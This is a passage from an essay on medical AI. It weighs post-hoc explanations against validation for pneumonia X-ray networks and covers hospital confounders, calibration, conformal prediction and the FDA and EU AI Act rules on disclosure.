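Durán and Jongsma also argue that an explanation raises the same problem as the model it explains. A heat map comes from an algorithm too, and a doctor who can't inspect the network usually can't inspect the program that explains it, so she needs another reason to believe the explanation. This is a good argument against accepting explanations without testing them, but researchers can test them, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays. Durán and Jongsma seem to allow for this. They say their account doesn't require transparency,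 but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. These statements are hard to reconcile unless Durán and Jongsma mean that a good explanation can add to the other evidence.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, because explanations from existing methods can mislead doctors about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and they warn against requiring explanations.

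One objection is that a model's average reliability doesn't tell a doctor how reliable it is for the patient in front of her. Suppose a pneumonia model is correct for 90 per cent of the patients it was tested on. Six in seven of them could stand for their X-ray, and the model was correct for 95 per cent of this group. The rest were too ill to leave their beds, and it was correct for only 60 per cent of them. The 90 per cent figure is correct overall, but a doctor who relied on it for a bedridden patient would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy.

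Defenders of validation can reply that the hospital should publish separate figures for bedside X-rays. That helps, but the same problem returns if this patient is also over 80 and has a pacemaker. Soon there are too few tested patients like her to give a useful figure, so the doctor has to judge how similar she is to the others.

An explanation could fill this gap only if it tended to look different when the output was wrong. In Chapagai and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, heat maps were poor at separating false positives from correct results, and the network's own score did better. Ghassemi argued in a 2020 talk that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because of the population it learned from, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report *Trust and accuracy*. The objection therefore shows that a doctor needs information about the case at hand,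 but not that this information has to explain the model.

### The comparison with drugs

In a randomised drug trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. The trial then supports the claim that the drug, at the dose tested, helps similar patients on average, but it usually can't show which patients the drug helped. Doctors prescribe drugs despite this gap between the average and the individual, so it would be unfair to reject medical models just because they have the same gap.

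Doctors use a drug trial's results in hospitals that took no part in the trial. This is reasonable because every box of tablets contains the same molecule, and human bodies work in much the same way everywhere. Doctors have much less assurance that an AI model will stay the same, or that it will work under similar conditions, from one hospital to the next. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the debate, quotes the objection that a model's trial results may not hold even in another hospital in the same city.

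An imaging model's accuracy can depend on the scanner in a way that aspirin's effect can't, because the model works from a picture of the patient, while the drug acts on the patient's body. A new scanner can change the picture's sharpness and contrast even when the patient's lungs haven't changed. If the model responds to those differences, its accuracy may fall.

New patients can be a problem for both drugs and models, but doctors know more about drugs than the comparison suggests. They may not know exactly why lithium steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the body. They can therefore expect trouble in a patient with failing kidneys and measure the lithium level in her blood. This partial knowledge helps them decide which differences between patients matter. Someone who knows only that a network was accurate in a trial lacks this guidance. A cardiology clinic using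 Clough and colleagues' heart network would have this problem, because the test left out many patients with other heart conditions.

A software update can make the comparison with drugs invalid. If the supplier retrains the network, its weights change, and the hospital no longer has the model that the earlier trial tested, though the product's name may stay the same. *Machine intelligence in healthcare* attributes doctors' trust in lithium to years of use that showed it to be effective and safe. A model that the supplier replaces every year can't build up a record like that.

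The remaining difference is that a tablet can work even if the doctor who prescribed it has doubts, but a model's warning does nothing unless somebody acts on it. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) discusses a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75 per cent of these cases on their own. On recorded calls, the system found more cases and found them faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those without them, because they rarely acted on the alerts properly.

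Amann and colleagues suggest that the dispatchers didn't trust the system. It raised many false alarms and didn't show its confidence level or which part of the conversation had triggered the alert. An explanation might have helped, though the trial didn't test one. Either way, the model's accuracy when tested alone didn't show that it would help patients.

The comparison with drugs therefore supports using the tested version of an opaque model under the conditions of the test, but gives much less support for using the model elsewhere. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies between institutions, and mention that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

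Many medical AI products have never had a drug-style trial. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, noted that the American regulator had cleared most AI devices as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. They also compared medical AI to a drug that a doctor prescribes without having read the trials, because she trusts the regulator and the experts who have. That trust is reasonable only if somebody has run good trials.

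### Apparent understanding

Babic and colleagues support testing, but their main argument is that post-hoc explanations don't offer what their supporters promise. The method they criticize trains a second, simpler model to imitate the black box's predictions, often only for patients similar to the current one, and the doctor sees this simpler model as the explanation. The simpler model can't match the black box perfectly, because then there would be no difference between the two. The reasons in the explanation may therefore not be the ones that produced the output.

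They call the result "ersatz understanding". The doctor feels that she understands the model, but she has only a story that fits its output. They argue that this is worse than knowing she doesn't understand, because a simple story can make her overconfident. The story can also make it harder to find the cause of a mistake, since investigators may examine the story instead of the model.

Another objection is that explanations can change a great deal when the input changes very little. This would worry a doctor, but it isn't always a fault in the explanation. Suppose a model scores how poorly a patient's kidneys and liver are working and uses the higher score as her risk. A patient who scores 2.0 for kidneys and 1.9 for liver has a risk of 2.0 because of her kidneys. If the scores were 1.9 and 2.0, the risk would still be 2.0, but because of her liver. A faithful explanation has to change completely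 between these two nearly identical patients, and smoothing out that change to reassure the doctor would make the explanation less accurate.

A broader objection is that an approximation can give real understanding. Holm compares simplified accounts of a network to the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the law still explains why a sealed container may burst when heated. A simplified account of a network might similarly help a doctor predict what the network will do.

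The comparison is helpful, but it sets a high standard. Engineers can rely on the gas law because experiments have shown where it works and where it fails, such as at very high pressures. Holm accepts that explanations of medical models would have to meet the standards of validated scientific models, and thinks researchers may yet manage this. Until they do, a doctor usually cannot tell whether the approximation holds for her patient.

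Some post-hoc explanations aren't approximations of this kind. CheXNet's heat map is a rearrangement of the pneumonia score, so Babic and colleagues' argument about imitation doesn't apply to it, but their worry about false understanding does. The map shows only where the network responded, and Holm points out that people tend to fill such gaps with what they already believe. A radiologist who sees an opacity under the highlighted area will probably assume that the network responded to the opacity.

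Babic and colleagues accept that explanations may help researchers produce ideas to test. A developer expects some of those ideas to be wrong and can discard them, but a doctor who has to decide on treatment the same day may not be able to.

### Models that are interpretable by design

If post-hoc explanations are so unreliable, one solution is to avoid needing them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring disagree with her about explanations in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), but they quote her reasoning that an explanation completely faithful to the model would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the original. Afroogh and colleagues later used much the same argument, and it has the same limit.

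Her alternative doesn't depend on that argument. Suppose a hospital uses a score that gives a patient 2 points for being over 75, 3 for low blood oxygen and 1 for confusion, and admits anyone with at least 4. An 80-year-old with low oxygen and no confusion scores 5. The patient's doctor can see that someone 75 or younger with the same symptoms would have scored 3 and gone home, and can decide whether that makes sense. The explanation can't misrepresent the model because the explanation is the calculation that produced the result.

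Understanding how a model decides matters most when its rules have to be fair. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts kidney damage to decide who gets a scarce dialysis machine. People who don't get one can reasonably ask what the rules were and whether they were the same for everybody. Babic and colleagues would use an interpretable model here even if it were less accurate.

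The main objection to requiring interpretable models is that they may be less accurate for some tasks. A simple model may do about as well as a complex one when the inputs are a few meaningful facts from a patient's record, but not when they are images. Babic and colleagues warn that insisting on interpretable models would mean giving up deep learning and its benefits. Doctors would understand a simpler model better, but it could miss cancers that a more complex one would have found.

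Even a model with a simple formula can be too large for a doctor to understand. A model that multiplied each pixel of a small 224-by-224 X-ray by a separate weight and added up the results would have 50,176 weights, and no doctor could learn much by reading them. Amann and colleagues note that a model is interpretable only if it is simple enough and has few enough inputs, which raises the question of whether inherently transparent models really exist.

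Being able to read a model may not help people find its mistakes. In her talk, Ghassemi described the study *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in which people were less likely to notice a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula than when it was a black box. Amann and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have distracted the participants.

Supporters of interpretable models can reply that the loss of accuracy is often smaller than people assume. Rafferty and colleagues' lung cancer model, which bases its diagnosis on named concepts, did nearly as well as an ordinary network, although the diagnoses of such models can also depend on information that the concepts don't show. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, compares post-hoc explanation, reliance on tested reliability, and interpretability by design, and finds the last the most promising.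 He judges them by whether they help a model work for new patients and help doctors make better decisions with it.

A well-known pneumonia case shows both the value and the limits of a readable model. A neural network that predicted patients' risk of death rated those with asthma as less likely to die than average. They had died less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the network to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could see and change.

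London replies that the network correctly predicted the risk of death under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. The proper safeguard, he argues, is to test it for that decision. He is right that seeing how a model weights asthma can't show a doctor whether asthma protects people or merely leads to better treatment. But somebody has to realise that the test is needed, and a doctor who saw that the model treats asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia would probably ask why. This advantage of seeing the weight disappears when the model's mistake sounds medically reasonable.

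### A defence of imperfect explanations

Hatherley and colleagues accept the critics' main premise that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning. But they argue that even an approximation can improve users' functional understanding of a model, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI.

They use "functional understanding" to mean roughly the ability to predict how the model's output will change when the input changes. They cite a 2021 experiment in which explanations improved this ability. A doctor who can make such predictions can better judge how much weight to give the output, even if the explanation is literally false, just as scientists learn from idealised models.

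In a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the black box alone. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones, which is what a safeguard should achieve.

They make the more limited claim that an explanation can be part of the doctor's evidence but can't show that an output is correct. The doctor also needs information about who built the system, how it was tested and where it is known to fail.

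They also accuse critics of a double standard, because doctors rely on human experts' reasons even though those reasons don't match how the experts reached their judgements and can be biased or too confident. They reject what they call the "silver bullet" thesis, that the black-box problem is a single problem with a single solution. If it is several problems, an explanation can help with one of them without solving the rest.

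One good study is enough to show that explanations can improve decisions, and the authors say more research is needed on when they do. But a hospital has to know whether a particular explanation will help its own doctors. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, heat maps did not adequately protect clinicians from biased models.

The comparison with human experts isn't exact either. Doctors can ask a colleague what she meant, notice that she hesitates, and remember how often she has been wrong, but they usually can't question a heat map. A fault in one product can also reach every hospital that bought it. Hatherley and colleagues reply that developers can reduce the risks, for example by making doctors record their own opinion or wait 30 seconds before seeing the model's output, or by showing several explanations instead of one. Kraft and colleagues' sleep study fits the suggestion about recording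 an opinion, since explanations helped most when professionals had scored the recording first.

One of their examples shows that a false explanation can still contain a good reason. A manager rejects a proposal and says there is no budget, when he is really worried about his own job. The lack of money is a good reason to reject it, even though it wasn't his reason. But he would still reject the proposal if the money appeared, so his stated reason doesn't reliably predict what he will do next.

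Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia because of a hospital tag on an X-ray, but the explanation wrongly attributes the diagnosis to an opacity in the left lung. If the doctor looks and finds the opacity, she has good reason to suspect pneumonia, even though the network didn't rely on it. But she would be wrong to expect the network to find the next patient's opacity if that X-ray has no tag.

### Where the sides part

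Part of the disagreement is about what a doctor owes her patient. Holm takes an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which a black-box system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why this treatment is likely to be better for her than a smaller operation. Holm argues that she and her doctor can't properly make the decision together without knowing why. He accepts that validation alone may be enough for some other medical decisions.

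Durán and Jongsma reply that the doctor has to explain the treatments and their consequences, not the algorithm. That seems to match what most patients want to know. But if the only argument for the larger operation is that the system ranked it first, the doctor has no medical reason to discuss. A post-hoc explanation might point to one, such as an inherited mutation that makes cancer in the other breast more likely. The doctor could then look up the evidence about that mutation, which would give the patient a reason even if the explanation was wrong about the system.

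Durán and Jongsma don't think a reliable prediction is enough to decide what to do, either. They describe an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Doctors who trust the prediction completely could still disagree, because some would give antibiotics at once for safety and others would wait for symptoms to avoid side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but question this distinction between trusting a result and being justified in acting on it, which is hard to maintain in medicine. A treatment ranking already depends on a judgment about which outcomes are better, and a patient who would rather avoid suffering than live longer needs to know if the ranking puts longer life first.

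The sides also disagree about whether anyone can know how reliable a model is for a particular patient. That depends partly on what else the doctor can check. If a model marks a broken wrist, she can look at the bone. If it predicts that a patient will get sepsis tomorrow, there may be nothing to see yet, so she depends much more on its record with similar patients. When a model acts without a doctor, nobody checks the individual result. The 2025 review of the debate finds the arguments against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not as a case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

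Finding out whether a partial explanation informs or misleads mostly requires experiments, which developers have seldom run. In *Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design*, Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2021) reviewed 68 studies that aimed to make imaging models transparent and found that only three had evaluated the result with its intended users. They also call the choice between validation and transparency artificial, since a hospital can have both. But when only the model or only its explanation has been well tested, a doctor still has to decide whether that is enough to rely on the model.

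## What evidence should decide whether to rely on a model's output?

A doctor who gets a positive result from a pneumonia model needs to know how often the model is right about patients like hers. A hospital can find out by testing the model on its own patients and on patients from other places, by running a trial, and by keeping records once the model is in use. To judge whether this result is likely to be a mistake, the doctor also has to consider the model's score, the image and the kind of clinic she works in.

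### Pneumonia models at other hospitals

In 2018, researchers usually tested an X-ray network on new patients from the hospitals that had supplied its training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and tried it elsewhere. They had 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia on X-rays that played no part in training:

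| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained on X-rays from one hospital did clearly worse at the other large hospital than at their own. The drops in Indiana were small enough to be due to chance, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

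The AUC of 0.931 looks odd because the network trained on X-rays from both hospitals did far better on their pooled patients than on the patients of either one. The gap arose because 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2 per cent at NIH. Ranking the pooled patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861. A network can rank patients this way if it can identify the hospital, and one that Zech and colleagues trained to do so was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from these two hospitals.

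To check that this was the cause, they made five training sets of 20,000 patients. Each set drew half its patients from each hospital, and 5 per cent of the whole set had pneumonia. Only the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied. When both hospitals had a rate of 5 per cent, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana, which supplied no training data. When Mount Sinai had 9.9 per cent and NIH had 0.1 per cent, the AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled patients, the highest of the five, and fell to 0.641 in Indiana, the lowest.

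A heat map might not reveal that a pneumonia network is relying on clues to which hospital took the X-ray. In a typical NIH X-ray, a hospital-recognition network could identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty from any one of about 36 of the 49 regions on its map. A pneumonia network's heat map could therefore highlight the lungs even if the network was responding to traces of the hospital's equipment there.

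Developing a model for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. The preprint of *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) describes a network that could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent), so here too a network could improve its pneumonia predictions by recognising which department an X-ray came from.

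Once developers know about such a confounder, they can sometimes train a network to ignore it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model trained to avoid using the direction of the X-ray beam. This model did better on another hospital's patients than an ordinary model.

A model's performance can also drop in external validation for reasons other than shortcuts. Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, and the Indiana patients were all outpatients, so the task differed somewhat between hospitals. One good external result does not rule out shortcuts either, since some, such as a patient's sex in the COVID-19 study, could work equally well at the next hospital. Zech and colleagues recommend testing on patients from a varied group of hospitals.

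### Testing on local patients

However varied those hospitals are, they may not include the one where the doctor works. Before its doctors start using the model, a hospital can run it on its own X-rays without showing them the outputs, then compare those outputs with its patients' eventual diagnoses.

Testing a model on an institution's own patients may not be enough if the test is old. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a network that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution. The second set extended eleven months further into the pandemic, but the periods overlapped, so time may be only part of the explanation.

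Local tests also need many patients, because only those with the disease count towards sensitivity. If a model's true sensitivity is 90 per cent, a test with 39 sick patients, as in Indiana, could easily give a figure between 81 and 99 per cent. With 200 sick patients, the range narrows to about 86 to 94 per cent, but a clinic where 2 per cent of patients have pneumonia would need about 10,000 X-rays to find that many cases.

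Results for subgroups matter because an average can hide a bad result for a minority, but measuring them requires even larger tests. *FUTURE-AI*, a set of guidelines by Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues (2021), cites a program that outlines the heart on scans. Its training data were balanced between men and women but came mostly from White patients. The program worked equally well for both sexes, but its accuracy was 93 per cent for White patients and 83 per cent for Chinese patients. The guidelines also cite a study of chest X-ray networks that missed disease most often in women and girls under 20, in Black patients and in patients with basic health insurance.

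A hospital can't check for such gaps without details such as patients' age and ethnicity. Lekadir and colleagues point out that developers often lose these details when they anonymise images, and recommend keeping the ones needed to compare groups. A supplier should also report how many sick patients each subgroup figure is based on, because a sensitivity of 90 per cent means little if the model found nine of only ten cases.

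### Trials of doctors working with the model

All these tests measure the model alone, and a model that does well alone may not help the people who use it, as happened in the Copenhagen trial of emergency calls. To learn whether patients benefit, researchers have to compare care with the model to care without it.

Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening compared two ways of reading mammograms in more than 105,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other group, an AI program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

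Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists using the program found 338 cancers among 53,043 women (6.4 per thousand), while radiologists working without it found 262 among 52,872 (5.0 per thousand). The program reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent, and the share of healthy women called back for more tests was almost the same in both groups.

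Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include some that the screening missed. The results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with the program and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers had set out to show that the program was not worse, and they did.

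The trial's results are much stronger evidence than an AUC, because they reflect the radiologists' mistakes as well as the program's. If the radiologists had accepted many of the program's errors, the results would have shown it. The trial didn't require anybody to explain how the program reached its scores. The marks on the mammograms were a kind of explanation, but every radiologist using the program had them, so the trial can't show whether the marks helped.

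The trial's results apply to one program, used in a particular way, in one part of Sweden. They don't cover a hospital letting the same program dismiss low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, because the trial didn't test that.

### After installation

A model can become less accurate even if the model itself hasn't changed. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, describe a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. One of its strongest predictors was a visit from a priest. If the hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits, the predictions could become less accurate even though the patients' illnesses were the same.

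Hospitals therefore have to keep checking a model for as long as they use it. The easiest thing to monitor is how often it gives a positive result, but that figure is hard to interpret. Suppose a pneumonia model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent, and 20 per cent of the hospital's patients have pneumonia. The model will flag 26 per cent of X-rays. If the figure rises to 34 per cent one winter, pneumonia may have become more common, because the model would flag that many if 30 per cent of patients had it. But it would also flag 34 per cent if pneumonia were as common as before and a new scanner had reduced the model's specificity to 80 per cent.

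To tell these apart, the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses, including some for patients the model did not flag. If doctors order further tests only for patients it flags, they will find its false alarms but few of the cases it missed. Lekadir and colleagues noted in 2021 that developers of imaging models rarely built in a way to monitor them.

### The same positive result in two clinics

Even if the hospital has done all this and the doctor knows that the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent for her patients, she also needs to know how common the disease is in her clinic to say how likely a positive result is to be right.

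Suppose a model is used on 1,000 patients in a clinic where 20 per cent have pneumonia. It flags 180 of the 200 who have it and 80 of the 800 who don't, so 180 of its 260 positive results are right, or 69 per cent. In a clinic where 2 per cent of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the model flags 18 of the 20 who have it and 98 of the 980 who don't, so only 18 of its 116 positive results are right, or 16 per cent.

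The general formula for the share of positive results that are right, called the positive predictive value, is

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

where π is the share of patients with the disease.

An explanation can't show this difference. CheXNet's heat map depends only on the X-ray and the network's weights, so the same X-ray would produce the same map in both clinics. The map could be perfectly faithful and highlight a convincing patch in the left lung, but a doctor in the first clinic would have good reason to suspect pneumonia, while a doctor in the second would probably be looking at a false alarm.

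In one test, Zech and colleagues took a network trained at NIH and set its threshold at each hospital so that it would catch 95 per cent of the pneumonias there. Its specificity was similar at the two large hospitals, at 24.7 per cent for NIH and 21.2 per cent for Mount Sinai, but a positive result was right 1.5 per cent of the time at NIH and 40.1 per cent of the time at Mount Sinai. Most of that gap came from how common pneumonia was among the patients. It appeared in 1.2 per cent of all the NIH X-rays and 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai ones, so a positive result from the network added little information at either hospital.

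Buyers should be careful with predictive values in published tests for the same reason. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* tested a commercial product on 948 emergency patients who were short of breath. Sensitivity was 95.4 per cent, specificity was 66.0 per cent, and 80.2 per cent of positive results were right. These figures imply that about 59 per cent of the patients had signs of pneumonia. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same but only 10 per cent of patients had signs of pneumonia, about 24 per cent of positive results would be right.

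### What a score of 0.40 means

A yes-or-no result treats a patient just above the threshold like one far above it. The score contains more information, but the doctor can read it as a probability only if the model is calibrated. That means that for every score p,

P(disease | score = p) = p

For example, 40 per cent of patients who score 0.40 should have the disease. A hospital can check this by grouping past patients with similar scores and counting how many in each group had the disease.

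Calibration is separate from the ability to rank patients by risk. A model that gave everyone a score of 0.20 in a clinic where 20 per cent of patients have pneumonia would be perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying who has it. A model with an excellent AUC can still give scores that are all far too high.

A model that is calibrated at one hospital may not be calibrated at another. A common check fits a line to actual risk against predicted risk, and the slope should be 1. For Zech and colleagues' networks, the slope ranged from 0.047 to 10.4. The lowest slope came from using the Mount Sinai network at NIH, where actual risk barely rose with the score. The highest came from using the NIH network at Mount Sinai, where actual risk rose much faster than the score.

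If only the frequency of the disease has changed, the hospital can correct the score. The method works with odds, which are the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new clinic / odds of disease in the old clinic)

Suppose the model is calibrated for a clinic where 20 per cent of patients have pneumonia, and it gives the patient with the cough and the fever a score of 0.40. Her odds of pneumonia are 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. If her clinic's rate is actually 2 per cent, we multiply 0.67 by the ratio of the two clinics' odds, 0.0204 / 0.25, and get 0.054, a probability of about 5 per cent. The correction fails if the patients also look different, for example because the second clinic sees pneumonia at an earlier stage, when less of it shows on an X-ray.

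Even a calibrated score is an average over all the patients who receive that score. Like an overall accuracy figure, it can mislead a doctor about a particular group, such as patients too ill to leave their beds.

### X-rays unlike the training data

A network will give a score to any image, including an X-ray of a hand or an X-ray with black and white reversed. Calibration doesn't make these scores reliable, because nobody has counted how often the network is right about such images.

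One remedy is to have the software check whether an image resembles the ones the network learned from. A simple version takes the representation of the new X-ray, z, and measures how far each number in it lies from that number's average in the training data, μₖ, in units of its usual spread, σₖ:

D² = Σₖ ((zₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

More refined versions also account for correlations between the numbers. The developer then calculates D for more ordinary X-rays and picks a limit that 99 per cent of the values fall below. If D for a new X-ray exceeds the limit, the software warns the doctor or withholds the score.

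This limit sets the false alarm rate at about 1 per cent, as long as ordinary X-rays don't change. It doesn't guarantee how many unusual images the check will catch. If the network's representation doesn't capture what is unusual about an image, D will be small and the image will pass. An image of a rare disease that looks like a common one would probably pass too.

The model won't necessarily get an unfamiliar image wrong, either. Since networks can recognise a hospital from almost any X-ray, a sensitive check might reject every image from a new hospital. Yet the networks trained at NIH and at Mount Sinai did nearly as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from their own hospitals. A warning is a reason to read the X-ray without the score, but it is not evidence that the patient is healthy when the score indicates illness.

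### Models that decline to answer

A model can also abstain, or give no output, when its prediction is too uncertain. Suppose it reports "no pneumonia" only when the probability of pneumonia is below 5 per cent, reports "pneumonia" only when it is above 90 per cent, and leaves the remaining cases to the doctor. If the probabilities are calibrated, fewer than 5 per cent of its negative reports and fewer than 10 per cent of its positive ones will be wrong.

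The guarantee holds only when the model is well calibrated, and a network can be very confident about an image it has misclassified. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, many of the more confident positive results in Hanoi were still false. When the model abstains, the doctor also gets no help with the patients for whom its predictions are least certain. In a clinic where pneumonia is rare, the model's confidence may hardly ever be high enough for it to report the disease.

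Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, returns a set of possible diagnoses instead of one diagnosis or none. The set will include the right diagnosis at a rate the hospital chooses in advance, such as 90 per cent. The method works with any model, even a badly calibrated one.

The hospital starts with patients whose diagnoses it knows and who played no part in training. For each of them, it takes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. The result is near 0 if the model was confidently right and near 1 if it was badly wrong. With n patients and an accepted error rate α, the hospital sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

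⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 patients and an error rate of 10 per cent, this is the 90th number. Suppose it is 0.75. For each new patient, the software then lists every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.75, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.25. If the model gives a patient 0.48 for pneumonia, 0.35 for heart failure, 0.12 for chronic lung disease and 0.05 for anything else, the set is pneumonia and heart failure.

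The guarantee depends on the new patient coming from the same population as the other 99. The number for her true diagnosis is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. Whenever it is, the set includes her true diagnosis.

The 90 per cent figure depends on the new patient and the earlier ones being exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. A new scanner or a move to another hospital breaks this condition. The prediction sets will still look the same, and nothing on the screen will show that the figure no longer holds.

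Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all patients, which can mislead a doctor in at least two ways. If 500 of 1,000 patients get a set with a single diagnosis, and the 100 or so errors the method allows all fall among them, one in five of these apparently certain diagnoses is wrong. And if 2 per cent of patients have pneumonia, software that answered "no pneumonia" for everyone would meet the target by being right 98 per cent of the time, yet miss every case.

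The usual fix for the second problem is to calculate a separate limit for each diagnosis, using only earlier patients who had it. Then at least 90 per cent of patients with pneumonia will have pneumonia in their set. This still holds if pneumonia becomes more or less common, provided that patients with pneumonia still resemble the earlier ones. But the method requires enough confirmed cases of every disease on the list, and a hospital may not have enough for rare diseases.

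### What American rules ask makers to disclose

A doctor can use little of this evidence unless the maker provides it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 29 January, explains which software qualifies. It has to meet all four of these criteria:

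1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or recommends, and doesn't replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

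Under the first criterion, any network that extracts findings from X-rays is ineligible for exemption from device regulation, however well its maker explains it. Software that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings may be exempt.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers state the software's purpose, the patients it is meant for and the information it needs. They should describe in plain language how it works, which data they used and how it performed in clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the data represent her patients. They should also name any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely. The output should also show gaps in the information about the patient being treated, such as a missing test result.

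One of the FDA's examples fails this test. The maker of software that suggests what to do after a mammogram discloses that the software was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. But the maker doesn't say which information the software takes from the patient's record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A post-hoc explanation could supply those variables, but the guidance sets no test of whether such an explanation is faithful.

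Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion either, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA cites automation bias, which it expects to be worse under time pressure. A program that uses a patient's records to estimate her risk of future heart trouble may avoid device regulation, but one that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours may not, and a sepsis alarm is still regulated as a device.

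The guidance isn't binding, and its list of disclosures applies to software whose makers seek the exemption. It doesn't cover what the makers of X-ray networks must disclose under the rules for devices. A hospital buying such a network could still use the list as questions for the supplier.

### What European rules will require

The European Union's AI Act classes many medical AI systems as high-risk. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, which known circumstances could affect its accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only where applicable. Abgrall and colleagues note that the Act sets no specific level of explainability and relies on documentation instead of mandating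 explanation tools.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 requires users, including hospitals, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and to monitor the system in use.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices because an amendment published on 24 July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI devices that need an outside assessment under device law, a year later than planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

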